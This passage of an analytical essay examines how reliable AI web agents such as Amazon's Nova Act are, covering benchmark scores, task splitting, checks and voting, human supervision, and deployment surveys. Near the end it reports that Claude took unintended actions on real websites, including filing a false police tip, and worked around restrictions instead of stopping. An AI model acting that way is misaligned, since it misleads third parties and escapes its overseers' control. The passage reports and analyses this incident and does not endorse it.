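| GPT-6 Astra | General model | 72.6% |
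| Claude Opus 5 | General model | 70.6% |
| Navigator n2 | Specialized model | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 62.7% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1's run, while OpenAI tested Astra on a subset of the tasks. Yutori, which makes Navigator n2, supplied some of the numbers on its own leaderboard. Navigator ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol there, but OpenAI reports 65.7% for Sol, which would put Sol slightly ahead.

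The difference between partial and full credit is much larger. Under strict scoring, Fable 5.1 got 41.7% and Simular Sai got 28.25%. Strict scoring is closer to Luan's measure of end-to-end success, and these scores are far from 100%. Speed has improved more clearly. OpenAI reported that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

Amazon built Nova Act for the browser, so Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* is a fairer test of it than OSWorld, which covers a whole desktop. *REAL* sets tasks on copies of real websites and checks the results automatically, much like a gym. The first version of Nova Act scored 63.5% and came eighth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 74.7%, and general models from Google and xAI also finished ahead of Nova Act. GPT-5 finished just behind Nova Act at 61.8%.

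This ranking is only a rough guide, because not every system attempted every task. The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears twice, at 71.8% and 41.1%, so the setup and the choice of tasks can matter more than the model. Still, the ranking gives no evidence that Nova Act was ahead of general models.

Nova Act's result may be better than its rank suggests. Chakraborty writes in *Boosting RL Solvability* that Nova Act uses a customized version of Nova 2 Lite, part of a model family that Amazon sells as fast and cheap. If the version tested on REAL also used a light model, coming close to the leaders was a good result for the training method. Customers who need an agent to run thousands of times a day may care more about cost than about ten points on a benchmark.

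The makers of general models also adopted training on actions, so their success is consistent with Luan's view that agents need it. But it counts against his bet that Amazon could use a new recipe to overtake them. He told Heath that each change of recipe gives newcomers an opening, because established labs have invested so much in the old one. Six months earlier, he had told Unsupervised Learning that he used to expect a lead in one kind of AI to carry over to the next, but had "seen so little compounding" in practice. Amazon's own recipe, however, starts from a model that already reasons well, and the established labs had the best of those.

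## Splitting tasks, human checks and early deployment

Luan's lab tried to make its agent dependable without waiting for better training. When Amazon released Nova Act in March 2025, it advised developers to break workflows into atomic commands, small instructions such as "search" or "check out" that can be checked separately. Amazon conceded that agents working from a high-level goal "still require constant human hovering and supervision".

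A developer writes the commands in plain English inside a Python program and puts ordinary code between them. This code behaves the same way every time. It can include assertions, which are tests that halt the program if a condition is false. A command can also include a warning, such as "don't accept the insurance upsell".

One of Amazon's demonstrations ordered a salad for delivery every Tuesday. A cautious version, with invented checks, could work like this:

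1. The program opens the restaurant's website and tells the agent to click on the password field. Playwright, Microsoft's software for controlling browsers, then types the password.
2. The agent receives the command "add one chicken salad to the cart".
3. The agent reads the cart and returns the items and the total in a fixed format. Ordinary code confirms that there is one chicken salad and that the total is under $20.
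4. If the check fails, the program empties the cart and repeats the second command once. If it fails again, the program stops and sends the owner a message.
5. If the check passes, the agent receives the command "check out and decline any extras".

VentureBeat explained that the model never sees the password because it is typed through Playwright. The check on the cart is weaker than it looks, because the same model fills the cart and reads it. If it confuses two salads when ordering, it may confuse them again when checking. Code that takes the item's name directly from the page would be a more independent check.

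Amazon's launch scores measured how well Nova Act carried out small commands. The model scored above 90% on internal tests of date pickers and pop-ups. Amazon also ran three public tests on Nova Act and two rival models.

| Test | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI's CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text: act on a piece of text | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon: act on a visual element | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
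| GroundUI Web: understand and use varied elements | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Nova Act led on both ScreenSpot tests and came last on GroundUI Web. Amazon used simple prompts for all three models and said the alternatives it tried didn't help. Even the best score in the table, 93.9%, is low for a single action, because an agent that got that share of its steps right would finish a ten-step workflow 53% of the time. Splitting a task into steps with that accuracy doesn't make the workflow reliable unless something catches the mistakes between steps.

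### What checks are worth

An agent that gets 99% of steps right could check its work at certain points in the 93-step workflow. If it found a mistake, it would redo the steps since the last check, but only once. Its chance of completing the workflow correctly would depend on where the checks are and how many mistakes they catch.

| Checks | Workflows completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
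| At the end only | 63% |
| Every 31 steps | 80% |
| After every step | 99% |
| After every step, but catching only half of mistakes | 62% |

Checking after every step adds little computing, since the agent repeats less than one step per run on average. It works so well because after a mistake the agent redoes one step instead of the whole run.

In the last row, the checks miss half of the mistakes, and most of the benefit is lost. Even unlimited retries raise the success rate only from 62% to 63%, because nearly all of the remaining failures go undetected and so don't trigger a retry. A developer in that position should improve the checks first.

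These figures assume that the program can reverse a failed step. It can empty a cart, but it can't recall an email or a truck that has already left. The figures also assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if the first failed because a page loaded slowly, but much less so if the agent misunderstood the form. If second attempts succeed only half the time, perfect checks after every step yield a success rate of 63% instead of 99%. In the METR data, repeated attempts at a task usually had the same outcome, which suggests that a second attempt is less likely to succeed after a failure.

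### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental case for splitting tasks. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models went wrong within a few hundred moves.

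The group gave every move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, then proposed the next move and the resulting position. The system collected proposals until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

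The mathematics is similar to that of the retries. If a single proposal is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right move wins with probability of at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three votes, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. For the 93-step workflow at 99% accuracy per step, a lead of two would raise the success rate from 39% to 99% and take about twice as much computation.

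Unlike checking and retrying, voting doesn't require anyone to write a test for each step, and it takes place before the action, so the system doesn't need to undo anything. But it depends even more on errors being independent. In a trial of 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never made a mistake on the same move. In the full puzzle, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

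Office software would probably produce many more shared errors. If two suppliers have nearly the same name, ten copies of a model given the same screen may all choose the wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the prompt or using different models. This might help when the prompt causes the confusion, but it wouldn't if the screen lacked the information needed to tell the suppliers apart.

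The puzzle was also unusually easy to split. Every step had the same form, and the position of the disks contained everything the next copy needed. The researchers also supplied a winning strategy, to test whether models can carry out a plan without also testing whether they can make one. In preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, they had agents divide up the problem themselves and called the results promising. That is still far from working out the steps of an unfamiliar company's invoicing process.

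### Who specifies the steps

For most business tasks, a person has to split the work into steps. They must know the work well enough to say what each step should achieve and how to check whether it did. The more exactly they specify the steps, the less the agent can do outside that workflow.

In 2024, Luan thought most companies were still far from having to trade breadth for reliability. He warned on Latent Space against fitting an agent too closely to its current uses or being "super prescriptive" about the steps it can take. A year later, his lab released a product and asked developers using it to prescribe a good deal of what the agent does.

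The need to split tasks seems to have lessened as the model improved. In Amazon's later account of the Rackspace and Alvee workflow, a single instruction triggered all 93 steps. The travel company Navan used one script to fill in payment forms from many hotel brands, after other agents had failed at the task. The password company 1Password used one prompt to log in to hundreds of websites. Tyler Technologies, which makes software for governments, found that Nova Act could follow test plans written for people.

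These examples partly support Luan's view that a better model can gain breadth without losing reliability. But each customer chose one kind of task, and a login prompt that works on hundreds of sites is general only in a narrow sense.

According to Amazon, the agent at its satellite internet business, Amazon Leo, works out how to perform a software test once, and ordinary code then replays the recorded steps. The replay is three times faster and needs no AI unless the interface changes. For a stable, repetitive task, this may be the best way to reach very high reliability, because most runs no longer depend on the model.

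### Supervised agents at Adept and unattended ones at Amazon

A human checkpoint, where a person reviews, corrects or takes over the work, can catch mistakes that nobody has written a test for. Adept's product relied on such checkpoints. When Latent Space's host asked whether people checked before the truck in Luan's example showed up, Luan said that customers' workers, who used to do every task themselves, had become supervisors. They started several tasks at once, could open any of them to see what the agent had done, and took over the ones that failed.

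Luan called this being "an augmentation company", rather than one that promises to automate a job completely. He said he believed in it on principle, but he also had a commercial argument. Customers who have people on hand to help can give an agent tasks slightly too hard for it. Those people's clarifications and corrections become training data, so the next model can do more and customers give it harder tasks. He thought this would improve Adept's models faster than selling full automation would.

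The argument is plausible, but the corrections would come mostly from runs where the agent stops and a person shows it what it should have done. A silent failure looks like a success, so it produces a correction only if somebody happens to review the run or complains later. Adept's agent could therefore have become good at getting unstuck while learning little about its most harmful mistakes.

When Amazon launched Nova Act, it wrote that once a workflow was working, there was "no need to watch it perform each action". A developer could run it on a schedule, without a visible browser window. This doesn't quite contradict Amazon's remark about constant supervision, because Amazon thought atomic commands and tests could replace the supervisor. But a workflow that has passed its tests can still fail later if the website changes, for example when a restaurant renames the salad the workflow is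 meant to order.

By December 2025, Amazon had moved back toward Adept's arrangement. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* said the agent could pass a problem to a human, and developers could have the system notify supervisors when a workflow needed them. The same announcement advertised over 90% reliability. Reframed's *AWS wants you to believe AI agents are ready for production* objected that the acceptable rate depends on what happens in the other 10% of runs, such as whether the agent books the wrong flight or changes the wrong customer's record. Handing problems to a person addresses this objection only when the agent notices the failure.

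### Deploying agents before they are reliable

Luan said that enterprises couldn't use anything short of the nines, yet he sold them agents whose failed runs went to the customers' own staff. This is consistent if the nines describe the person and the agent together. The agent can then be much less reliable, as long as checking its work takes little effort.

Suppose a form takes a clerk ten minutes, and checking the agent's version takes one minute and catches every mistake. The clerk redoes the wrong ones by hand. With an agent that is right 60% of the time, each form takes the clerk five minutes on average. With a 95% agent, it takes a minute and a half. If checking takes seven minutes instead, the average rises to eleven minutes with the 60% agent, which is slower than doing every form by hand, and to seven and a half with the 95% agent. An agent with Luan's figure of 60% could therefore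 be useful or useless, depending on how long its work takes to check.

Companies that deployed agents in 2025 mostly kept them under close human supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams, 16 laid out the sequence of tasks in advance.

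Reliability was still the developers' biggest challenge, but Pan and colleagues found that teams had put agents into production by limiting the harm a failure could cause. One agent could diagnose faults in a live system but not change anything, so it wrote reports for engineers. Others worked in an isolated copy of the system until their output passed a set of tests. Some teams had a second model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and spot-checked the rest. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who could spot errors before customers did.

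This is good evidence against the strict claim that agents must be highly reliable before anyone deploys them. It also fits poorly with Luan's preferred remedy, reinforcement learning. Only one of the 20 teams used a model trained that way for its task, and 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training. The teams got reliability mainly from the design of the system around the model. The study provides little evidence about how many companies gave up, though, because it covers deployed agents and draws heavily on the researchers' professional networks.

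Of the ten customers and internal teams that Amazon featured in its two 2025 announcements about Nova Act, four used it mainly to test software, where mistakes usually do little harm. Hertz, for example, had it create, change and cancel reservations to see whether its website worked. When a test agent clicks the wrong button, the usual result is a false alarm that an engineer dismisses. A missed bug is more serious, but Hertz would be no worse off than if it hadn't run the test. Other customers automated payment forms and benefit applications, which leave less room for error.

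Programming is the largest example of people using agents that still need help. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The 88% figure measures human involvement, not errors, and it shows that the lab found agents worth using long before it could leave them alone. Code suits this arrangement because automated tests catch many errors and engineers can usually reverse a change.

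Even there, checking takes time. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identified human review as the next bottleneck. As agents produce more, reviewers' lack of time limits how much a company can use, as one would expect from Luan's appeal to Amdahl's law. Higher reliability then becomes valuable again, because reviewers can sample the work instead of reading all of it.

Consumer agents have spread with less formal oversight. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). OpenAI launched its own personal agents in September 2026 for customers on more expensive plans. On December 2, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta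 Muse*. These agents can send email and make purchases, actions that are hard to undo. The sign-ups are evidence that people will try such agents, but they don't measure how many people trust them with anything important.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows what can go wrong when people don't monitor agents closely. The company found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune reported that in one case a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

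In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is the opposite of the failure Luan described in 2024, in which the run ends and a person takes over. The incidents show that a more resourceful agent can be harder to supervise, because it can get past obstacles that would have stopped a weaker one. They don't show how often Claude works around restrictions.

Luan's successor, Bryan Silverthorn, still thought in July 2026 that poor reliability was slowing companies' adoption of agents. He told VentureBeat's conference that enterprises were hesitating because the technology "isn't predictable enough", according to *Amazon* (2026), an account of the talk by Enterprise DNA, which sells help with deploying agents. Silverthorn cited Cisco research in which 85% of enterprises were piloting agents and only 5% had put them into production. Those figures don't establish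 the cause, since security reviews, cost or a disappointing pilot could also keep an agent out of production.

Luan advised managing agents like interns, which is what his researchers called theirs. Managers should decide which risks they can accept, keep agents away from systems they could damage, and make sure that someone can undo their work. His lab tolerated occasional errors because the agents sped up its research, VentureBeat reported. It could recover from those errors because it had backups and could repeat failed experiments. A company whose agent pays suppliers would need a similarly easy way to get the money back.
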